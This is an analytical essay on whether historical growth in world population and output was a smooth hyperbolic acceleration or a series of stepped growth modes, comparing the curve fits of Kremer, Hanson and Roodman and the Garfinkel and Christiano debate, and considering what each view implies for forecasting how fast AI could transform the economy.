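# Whether human progress has been continuous or moved in steps, and what that implies for forecasting AI

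## The question and the terms it needs

For most of their existence, humans lived by hunting and gathering. They took up farming roughly ten thousand years ago and industry within the last three centuries. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) estimates that gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Growth is faster now than it was in antiquity, but researchers dispute how it became faster. They ask the same question about much older changes, such as the origin of life and of the complex cell.

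Some readers of the historical record see one continuous acceleration. More people and more output yield more ideas, which raise output again, so growth keeps speeding up, and farming and industry are steep stretches of a single curve. Others see long periods of steady growth with a few transitions between them. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a period a growth mode, and his *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the last two million years into hunting, farming and industry. A reader can also accept one step without expecting more. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does, and that a future explosion of growth is therefore less likely than some forecasters suppose. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued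 that this century may be the most important in history, granted in *A note on historical economic growth* that the fit between the past and steady acceleration is reasonable but ambiguous.

The question matters for forecasting AI because the two views imply different amounts of warning. If progress accelerates smoothly, AI that remakes the economy in a year should come after AI that remakes it over several years, and people will see the change coming. If progress moves in steps, the recent trend may be poor evidence about what comes next. A forecaster in 1700 who projected the growth rate of the farming era would have missed the faster growth that industry brought. Hanson extrapolates from the steps themselves, but three growth modes are a small sample.

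The difference already affects decisions about releasing AI systems. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks about as well as a person) to arrive in one discontinuous moment. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to practise on earlier systems, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from it. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and of leaning towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) allow for both expectations in *Artificial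 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

The question came to AI from economic history. In June 1998, Hanson suggested in an online message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years, might within about 50 years start doubling every one month to four years. In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), over whether AI would transform the world over decades, as industry did, or within anything from hours to a few years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) restated the case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Roodman and Garfinkel published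 their rival studies of the growth record in 2020. Late in 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length, and the blogger Scott Alexander summarised their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The speed of takeoff remains one of the main disagreements that Sarma and colleagues list.

### Growth rates and doublings

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it increases in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate, which for low rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) puts the average growth of US output per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year, or one doubling every 41 years. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew by about 3.7% a year.

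Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. It can be slow, as in a village that gains one inhabitant per thousand each year. In superexponential growth the rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate rises so steeply with the size of the quantity that a projection reaches infinity at a finite date.

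Two equations show the difference. Write y for the quantity, dy/dt for its increase per unit of time, and s and B for constants.

- Exponential: dy/dt = s · y
- Hyperbolic: dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), with B greater than zero

Dividing each side by y gives the growth rate. In the exponential case it is s, whatever the size of y. In the hyperbolic case it is s · y^B, so each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles, and each doubling of y takes half as long as the one before.

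*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) gives an example of this kind. A world starts with 100 million people in year 0. Its population takes 1,000 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Years it takes | Year it ends | Population | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1000 | 200 million | 0.07% |
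| 2nd | 500 | 1500 | 400 million | 0.14% |
| 3rd | 250 | 1750 | 800 million | 0.28% |
| 4th | 125 | 1875 | 1.6 billion | 0.56% |
| 5th | 62.5 | mid-1937 | 3.2 billion | 1.1% |
| 10th | about 2 | early 1998 | 102 billion | 43% |

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the year 2000. The sum of the doubling times, 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … years, approaches 2,000 but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two thousand years. The population at any date is 200 billion divided by the number of years left before 2000.

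No real population can do this, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As Alexander notes, world population left its hyperbolic path around 1960. A projected infinity is best taken as a sign that something in the process must change before that date. Not all superexponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. If successive doublings took 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and 200 years (1,000 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), each would be shorter than the last, but the total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would never become infinite.

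The imaginary world also shows that a sharp bend in a chart of world output is not, by itself, evidence of a step. That world completes four doublings in its first 1,875 years and six more in the next 123. Its historians would surely write of a revolution in the twentieth century, and an ordinary chart would show a flat line that suddenly turns upward. But the same rule applied in year 1 as in year 1990, and only the size of the population changed in that century.

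### What "discontinuous" means

Writers on AI use "discontinuous" to mean three different things. Suppose a quantity grows by 7% a year, doubling about every ten years.

- **A jump in level.** The quantity quadruples overnight and then goes on growing at 7%. It has gained twenty years of progress at once, but its growth afterwards is no faster than before.
- **A change in growth rate.** Nothing happens overnight, but from some year onward the quantity grows by 70% a year. The chart has a corner in it and no gap.
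- **Mere speed.** The quantity has always grown by 70% a year and still does. The chart has neither gap nor corner, and the quantity doubles every 16 months.

Hanson's modes are changes in growth rate and do not require a jump in level. AI forecasters mostly use "continuous" to mean "on trend", so a new observation is continuous if it matches what one would have extrapolated from past data. Under this definition, fast progress can still be continuous. Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on which trend the forecaster had in mind. The imaginary world's twentieth century would have been on trend for someone who had fitted a hyperbola, but would have astonished someone who had fitted an exponential curve.

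Confusing these senses has practical consequences. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written at MIRI, complains that OpenAI treats a continuous world as a manageable one while also expecting the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Its charge that OpenAI foresees centuries of change within a few years goes somewhat beyond OpenAI's words, since OpenAI said that the transformation would start within a few years but not how long it would take. But the main objection holds, because a change can be predictable without being safe.

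In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every millimetre but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a report for Open Philanthropy in which Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the calendar time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimates that this will take about three years.

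Smooth progress can still be dangerously fast. A capability that doubles every four months grows by just over half a percent a day, so no single day would look remarkable, but in three years it would multiply by 512. If a regulator wrote a rule for today's system and took three years to pass it, the system in use when the rule took effect would be about 500 times as capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats speed as a danger in its own right because the costs of adjustment plausibly rise with the pace of change, and laws, regulators and infrastructure may fall behind.

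Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that AI capabilities grow approximately continuously relative to inputs, such as computing power and research effort, but does not assume it over calendar time. Capabilities should therefore not leap while inputs rise slowly. But if AI systems begin to do the research, the inputs may surge, and according to the plan, people could then have very little time to react.

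### Time scale and measure

Whether a change counts as abrupt depends partly on the time scale. Industrialisation is the standard example. On a chart of the last ten thousand years, the past two centuries take up only the final fiftieth, and at the US growth rate of 1.7% a year, output per person multiplies 29-fold in that time. To someone living through it, the same growth is an improvement of less than 2% a year, which the effects of harvests and recessions can easily hide. Inventors went from gears to steam engines to railways over decades, and industrialisation did not happen in any single year. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI will arrive "as gradually as industry did" means little without a unit of time.

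The scale of the axes also affects how growth looks. On ordinary axes, Roodman's GWP series is nearly flat for most of history and then rises steeply. When Roodman plotted output against the time remaining before 2047, with both on logarithmic scales so that each tenfold change took up the same distance along its axis, the points lay close to a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from it.

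The answer also depends on what is measured. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while world output has accelerated over ten thousand years. Part of the reason is that for most of history the world had a Malthusian economy, in which better technology led to more people rather than richer people. Alexander suggests that the Industrial Revolution may have left the path of total output unchanged and only shifted the gains from larger populations to higher incomes. If so, it was a break in income per person but not in total output. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by equal amounts each year rather than by equal percentages, and that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

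Skill and its effects can also change at different rates. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's side of the argument with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, makes society unrecognisable. The performance of the best single device is the most erratic measure of progress, because some devices do nothing until they work. The Wright brothers' aircraft made powered flight possible, but it made no visible difference to how much freight or how many passengers the world moved that year.

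Totals can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a change until late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this argument about GDP. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.1% of an economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In the first year AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to overall growth, too little for a statistician to notice. In the tenth year it adds 28 points. The acceleration would be visible in GDP for perhaps three or four years, even though the AI sector had been doubling for all ten. Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff is based on the total, since it requires world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

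## Curves fitted to world population and output

Both the smooth and the stepped views of growth are based on curves that researchers have fitted to long series of estimates for world population and output. The best-known early curve was a hyperbola that reached infinity on a date that has now passed.

### The population hyperbola

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population covering the two thousand years up to 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three supposed that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, so that their growth rate rises with their numbers. That assumption leads to a formula:

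population = K ÷ (years left before doomsday)^k

"Doomsday" is the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. The curve fit the estimates best with K at 179 billion, k at 0.99, and doomsday in 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. It typically differed from them by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, halving the time left before doomsday almost exactly doubles the population, as in Alexander's imaginary world. The growth rate in any year is about 1 divided by the number of years left.

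The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek, and its eleven-year margin of error is too wide to identify a specific day. But von Foerster and colleagues did defend the fit itself. They calculated that, with the evidence of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

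The formula's population estimates stayed close to the actual figures for another three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists 3.0 and 5.3 billion for those years, so actual population was slightly ahead of the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind from about 1993. The growth rate fell short much earlier. The formula required growth of 2.1% a year by 1980 and 2.7% by 1990, but Kremer's figures show an average of 1.8% for the decade between. Anyone who checked only total population would have thought the formula still held for more than ten years after growth had fallen short.

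For 1 January 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people. The actual figure that year was about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had halved by 2020. By 2026 it was a little under 1%. The latest United Nations projection, reported in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), has population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that holding population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly below half that level, according to IBTimes UK.

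Kremer tested the idea behind the hyperbola more directly. If population grows hyperbolically with an exponent near 1, its growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer assembled 38 estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which give 37 intervals, and compared the average growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. The best straight line was:

growth rate (% a year) = 0.524 × population (in billions) − 0.002

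Kremer's straight-line fit of population growth rates against population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Its constant term is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population. The coefficient hardly changes when the sample starts in 200 BC, and three other population series give coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer let the growth rate depend on a power of population, the best-fitting exponent was between 0.9 and 1.4. He attributes the pattern to larger populations having more inventors.

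The 92% is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. Before 1700, growth never exceeded 0.25% a year in any of Kremer's intervals, so any line that starts near zero will pass close to those points. Most of the variation comes from the last two centuries. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, because short ones are noisier, the share fell to 62%.

Kremer also looked for breaks by testing whether separate lines before and after a given date fit significantly better than one line throughout. On the full sample, the test showed no break at 1800, around the time of the Industrial Revolution. It could detect one when the data stopped in 1960, which removed only the last two decades of a million-year series. The weighted version also showed little evidence of a break at 1970, although Kremer believed that something had changed, because richer families were having fewer children. Kremer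 was right, but the test was too weak to show it. For a population of 8.3 billion, the regression line gives growth of 4.3% a year, more than four times the actual rate.

### A sequence of exponentials

Hanson fitted curves to output instead of population, because wealth has grown faster than the number of people over the last century. He started with a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated early output from estimates of early population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates and extended the series back to two million BC, which gave 54 data points.

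The simplest version of Hanson's model adds up several terms, each growing at its own constant rate. At first the slowest-growing term is by far the largest, so total output grows at about the same rate as that term. A faster-growing term starts out tiny, eventually overtakes it, and then sets the total's growth rate. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. Three had natural names (hunting, farming and industry), but the fourth, which doubled every 58 years and was largest between 1730 and 1903, did not. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too quickly.

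Hanson therefore tried another way of joining the modes. If x is the contribution of the old mode and y that of the new one, then:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, combination. When a is 1, output is the sum of the contributions. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and as a grows without limit, output approaches the larger contribution. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and at 0.094 for the more gradual transition from farming to industry.

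| | Sum of four terms | CES combination of three modes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed term | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Farming becomes largest | 4700 BC | 4856 BC |
| Industry becomes largest | 1903 | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

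The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

Under the CES formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight of the new mode is y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a). With a at 0.094, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths, compared with 40 years in a plain sum of the same two modes. The shift from hunting to farming takes about 2,400 years. In Hanson's preferred version, the CES one, the Industrial Revolution is therefore a change in growth rate that takes more than four centuries and was half complete in 2020. World output was doubling about every 15 years, which the plain sum treats as industry's full speed. The CES version treats it as halfway to a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

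These figures come from Hanson's revision of May 2000. The abstract of the December 2000 version describes the same two models and the same contrast between a sharper farming transition and a smoother industrial one, but forecasts that the next mode would double output in days rather than weeks. Hanson kept the industry figures in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, in which output doubles every 15 years and the doubling time is slowly approaching six years.

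To check the models, Hanson refitted both to the data up to 1900 and projected them to 2000. World output in the series grew 37-fold over that century, compared with projections of 35-fold from the four-term sum and 22-fold from the CES version. The CES version's estimate of industry's doubling time (6.4 years) was almost right, but its projected date for industry's takeover was 2060. Hanson concludes that such models are better for estimating growth rates than timing.

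The version that fits the whole series slightly better therefore gave the worse forecast. Even the sum's success is not quite a forecast, since Hanson had already seen the twentieth-century data when he chose the form of the model. The years since publication are a cleaner test. From 2000 to 2019, the sum implies that output grew 2.4-fold and the CES version implies 2.7-fold, while in Roodman's series output doubled. Part of the gap comes from the data, because DeLong (1998) had multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist then. If that allowance continued at its average pace, the actual figure would be about 2.3-fold, close to the plain sum but still well below the CES version.

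The comparison of errors is also biased toward the exponential models. Each has eight adjustable constants, whereas a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three, and a curve with more constants can nearly always fit the same points more closely. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, systematically measures how well their curves fit. Kremer was the only exception Roodman had found.

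The exponential terms in Hanson's model cannot literally describe something that existed all along. A term that doubles every 15 years and dominated the world economy in 1903 would have been less than a billionth of a billionth of one person's output in the year 1. Hanson suggests instead that a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. On that reading, the size of the economy determines when growth speeds up, as it does in a hyperbola, but growth speeds up in a few large steps.

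### Output with random shocks

Roodman's model returns to a single rule for the whole of history and adds luck. In simplified form:

growth rate = s × output^B + δ + a random shock

The constant δ stands for steady losses, such as equipment that wears out and skills that people forget. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and because growth depends on size, a shock in one century affects every later one. Including shocks means the model gives a probability for every level of output at every date instead of a single path, so a researcher can ask how unusual the actual history was.

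Roodman fitted the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using one observation per decade after 1950. The best estimate of B was 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5. Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The timing of growth varied by thousands of years between simulations. In a smaller batch of twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one simulation and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

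Starting from the output of 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output avoidable.

Some arithmetic shows what that date requires. Leave out the shocks and δ, so that the growth rate is s × output^B. The quantity output^(−B) then falls by the same amount, B × s, every year, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. The time this takes works out as:

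years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

With B at 0.55, the curve reaches infinity about 61 years after the point where growth is 3% a year. Growth would have to be 6.5% in 2019 for the curve to reach infinity 28 years later, in 2047. World output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, which would put infinity 49 years away, so growth had already fallen well below the curve.

The model still gives 2047 because growth in it depends only on the current size of the economy. It treats a run of slow decades as chance, with no effect on the next year's growth. Simulated economies that start from 2019 output therefore begin growing at about 6.5% a year, as if the slowdown had ended in 2019.

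The predicted date also moves later as new data arrive. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds similar instability over longer spans: growth between the years 0 and 500 implied that the curve would reach infinity between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied a date of about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the late twentieth century.

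Errors in the ancient data affect the date far less than the choice of quantity does. When Roodman raised and lowered the figures, changing the oldest the most, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. Fitting the same equation to population gives 2175. Like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, the 16-year range covers chance and imprecise estimates but assumes that the equation is right.

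Roodman also used the model to look for breaks. For each date, Roodman fitted it only to earlier data, simulated the next stretch many times and checked where actual output fell among the results. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though by then the fit included the start of industrial growth. The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low relative to the simulations.

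Roodman (2020), an early abstract, reports a p-value of about 0.1 for the nineteenth-century surge, meaning that a surprise that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten if the model were right. By itself, this is weak evidence of a break. But Roodman tested fourteen dates, and if the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur in only about 1% of histories. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

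A simpler calculation gives much the same result. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using a version of DeLong's series that doesn't adjust for new goods. If B is 0.55, each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before.

| Doubling ended | Years it took | Years expected from the doubling before |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – |
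| 1570 | 600 | 680 |
| 1765 | 200 | 410 |
| 1860 | 100 | 137 |
| 1900 | 40 | 68 |
| 1940 | 40 | 27 |
| 1960 | 20 | 27 |
| 1975 | 15 | 14 |
| 1995 | 20 | 10 |
| Not complete when Christiano wrote | over 20 | 14 |

The three doublings that ended between 1765 and 1900 were much faster than the rule implies, and those since 1975 have been much slower. The rule fits the average acceleration over two thousand years, but not the surge of industrialisation or the slowdown that followed.

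### How logarithmic axes flatten the revolutions

Roodman's chart shows output lying very close to a straight line, even though the model misses the Industrial Revolution, because the chart uses logarithmic scales for both output and the time left before 2047. Any hyperbola becomes a straight line on such a chart if the end date is right. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out about their own chart in 1960.

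Roodman's horizontal axis gives each recent year more space than each distant one. The 5,000 years from 10,000 to 5000 BCE would fill more than 40% of an ordinary time axis, but they take up only about 9% of this one. The two centuries since 1820 take up about a third, though they are less than 2% of the time. Industrial growth that would look nearly vertical on ordinary axes therefore becomes a moderate slope, while the slow early growth of farming looks steeper. The vertical axis makes errors look small. Output rose about 46,000-fold over the whole period, so a point that is wrong by a factor of two lies only 6 or 7% of the chart's height from the line.

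A deviation that looks small against Roodman's line can be a large gap in output, as in 1820. The line passes through $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Extended backwards, it gives about $1.9 trillion for 1820, about two and a half times the $741 billion in Roodman's series. Output had lagged behind the line for centuries and was starting to catch up in 1820, so the 1820 figure is below the line but above a forecast made from earlier data.

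The same kind of chart can also be read as showing steps. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted human population on double logarithmic axes, and Roodman reports that the chart showed a series of rising waves for toolmaking, farming and industry. On these axes, constant percentage growth climbs and then flattens out, because each further stretch of the horizontal axis covers less time. A sequence of ever faster exponentials therefore looks like a staircase with rounded steps. Hanson modelled these steps, while Roodman modelled the straight line that can be drawn along them from bottom to top.

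### Similar fits, different futures

The choice between the curves matters most after the data end. Hanson's two versions are fitted to the same 54 points, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. From 2020 to 2100, the plain sum projects world output growing about 40-fold, and the CES version about 200-fold. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around the middle of the century. A small difference in fit to past data is a poor reason to choose between forecasts that far apart, especially when the curve with the better overall fit did worse on the twentieth century.

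A good fit does not identify the cause of the growth either. Kremer noticed that a variable that rises exponentially with the calendar year can, for some growth rates, displace population from the regression. That would mean growth sped up with time, regardless of the number of people. Kremer rejected this explanation for two sensible reasons that don't come from the fit: few economic quantities had grown exponentially over the period, and there was a theory behind the link with population.

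The curves also cannot show whether the slowdown since the 1970s is a pause or a lasting change. A few decades of data are too few to tell, as were Kremer's two observations after 1970. In Hanson's models, the growth rate can rise or level off but never fall. In Roodman's, slow growth is bad luck that should soon end. Roodman accepts that the world may have moved permanently to a slower path, but points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. AI Impacts leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

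A few points at the early end of the series can reverse the result. Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and makes an eventual explosion almost certain from the outset. A fit that starts in one million BCE, and uses annual data after 1950, gives the humans of that time a 98% chance of never taking off. The longer series adds just three early observations, all based on population figures that Deevey published in 1960. Hanson had already discarded those figures as forty-year-old speculation.

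## How reliable the early numbers are

Newer estimates have replaced Deevey's early figures, but they rest on little more evidence. No country took a modern census until the late eighteenth century, and most took their first in the nineteenth. Historians have estimated England's population for every year back to 1541 by starting from the 1841 census and working backwards with counts of births and deaths. Few places have the records for that, and none exist for 5000 BCE.

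### Where the figures come from

Many long-run series draw on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which gives populations for countries and regions at intervals of a century or half-century, in some cases back to 400 BCE. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the atlas's method as educated guesswork. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had "not often" pulled their figures out of the sky. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BCE, but the evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They found no useful data for Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they gave it half of Iran's population in every year before 1900.

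Where they had no records, McEvedy and Jones often estimated a population from how many people its kind of economy could feed, or from a similar country's growth rate. They also defended a low world total for the year 1 by arguing that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted. If they chose figures because they looked exponential, we can't use those figures to test whether growth was exponential.

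Agreement between books is also weak support for the early numbers, because compilers consult one another. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus on world population since 1650 to the work of Walter Willcox, which Alexander Carr-Saunders and John Durand modified and the United Nations then endorsed in its publications. Willcox wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the global impact of European expansion, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably distorted the result.

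Even so, published estimates of world population disagree, and the gap between them is wider for earlier dates. In a comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau, estimates for 1900 range from 1.55 to 1.76 billion, a gap of 14%. The gap for 1850 is 24%. Estimates for 1750 range from 629 to 961 million, a gap of 53%.

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so economists estimate it by multiplying an estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence. At $400 a person, for example, the $1.6 billion that Roodman gives for 10,000 BCE corresponds to 4 million people. As long as the assumed income hardly changes, output grows at the same rate as population. If a curve fits ancient population, its fit to ancient output is therefore not independent evidence for it.

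### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

As far as Garfinkel could establish in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the figures in Kremer's paper for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel also asked what the series would show if it were accurate. The test models the population growth rate as a constant times population^B, where B has the same meaning as in Roodman's model. On data up to 1700, the 95% interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, but excludes 1, the value implied by Kremer's theory that the growth rate is proportional to population.

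Kremer's series contains about seven doublings of population between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Over those doublings, the growth rate would have risen elevenfold if B were 0.5, or fallen by about 60% if B were −0.2. The interval is wide enough that the data are compatible with either history, even if the population figures are accurate.

As Garfinkel adds later observations one by one, B does not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. But if longer intervals get more weight, which is reasonable because their average growth rates are less noisy, B is above zero for most of the record. That result depends mainly on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which roughly covers the beginning of farming. Without it, B again stays close to zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

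The full series does give a B well above zero, as Kremer found, but Garfinkel points out that a single step would produce the same result. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterwards, all the fast growth would happen when the population was large. A regression of growth on size would then show a strong positive link, even though size did not cause the growth. Researchers can only tell a long acceleration from a one-off transition by looking at the centuries before the transition, where the data are worst. This is why Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well as a long acceleration.

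### The replies

Christiano accepts that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are poor. The population estimate for the year 1 could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of two, which would be enough to invalidate any inference about growth in that period. Christiano does not think this helps the case for steps. The figures show faster growth between 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, which suggests acceleration, but slower growth than a smooth acceleration would predict. Discarding them therefore removes evidence both for and against smooth acceleration.

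Christiano thinks the remaining evidence favours the smooth account. A theory of three separate exponentials needs more constants than one hyperbolic rule, so it has many more possible versions, and each starts out less probable. It also fits the period after 1500 badly, because it implies a switch from one steady growth rate to another, whereas the growth rate kept rising throughout. Christiano suspects that people take the three exponentials seriously only because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Someone who dismisses McEvedy and Jones as guesswork should be equally wary of that traditional account.

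Garfinkel replies that nobody should expect growth during a transition to look like a sum of two exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly around the world. The figures after 1500 are also less reliable than they look. Potatoes and maize reached Europe and Asia from the Americas at the start of the period, and may have caused much of the population growth by themselves. These points are fair, but they make the stepped account harder to test. Hanson's gradual switch between modes could account for the rising growth after 1500, but it requires an extra constant for each transition.

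Christiano's best argument depends on only three population figures. Suppose the world's population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE. The earlier period is 10,000 ÷ 1,700 = 5.9 times as long, so the population would have grown by a factor of 5^5.9, or about 13,000. If 200 million people were alive in the year 0, only about 15,000 would have been alive in 10,000 BCE, when humans had already settled nearly the whole planet. That cannot be right, so growth must have sped up at some point between the start of farming and the start of industry.

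But the result depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If the true population then was twice as large, it grew only 2.5-fold by 1700, and the same calculation gives about 220-fold growth over the earlier period. Christiano's own milder case, in which population doubled between 0 and 1500, gives about 100-fold. That would put the world population in 10,000 BCE at 2 million, which is no longer absurd. Christiano concedes that whether there is a conflict at all depends on this one doubtful number.

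The two also disagree about causes. Garfinkel lists ways industrial economies differ from farming ones, including fossil fuels, widespread education, modern finance and organised research. Christiano replies that a long list counts against a sudden change, because if seven things drive growth and each varies independently, their combined effect should be fairly smooth. A sudden change would require some reason for all seven to change together. Garfinkel thinks they may have triggered one another, but grants that historians' accounts of how this happened are never very satisfying.

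Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's study argues against a B of exactly 1, although growth is superexponential for any B above zero, including Roodman's own value of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed and proposed a test, which is that B should not be significantly below 0.5 when estimated from accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700. The interval of −0.2 to 0.5 reaches about 0.5, so the data don't clearly fail this test, but it also includes zero, so they don't rule out exponential growth.

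Roodman's complaint that researchers rarely measure how well their curves fit the data applies to Garfinkel too. Without an explicit model of the errors, nobody can say which curve fits better, because any curve fits any data if the researcher may attribute every discrepancy to chance. Standard methods assume that the discrepancies are independent, and a wrong curve usually violates this assumption. For instance, if a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, every later discrepancy has the same sign. Kremer checked for such patterns, so Roodman thinks Garfinkel's criticism of the regressions is overstated. But Roodman admits that with data this bad, researchers may learn no more from sophisticated statistics than from informal argument.

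Roodman concedes that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But the episodic account lacks a simple theory in which the present state of an economy determines when the next episode begins. Garfinkel concluded that the continuous and episodic accounts are comparably plausible.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

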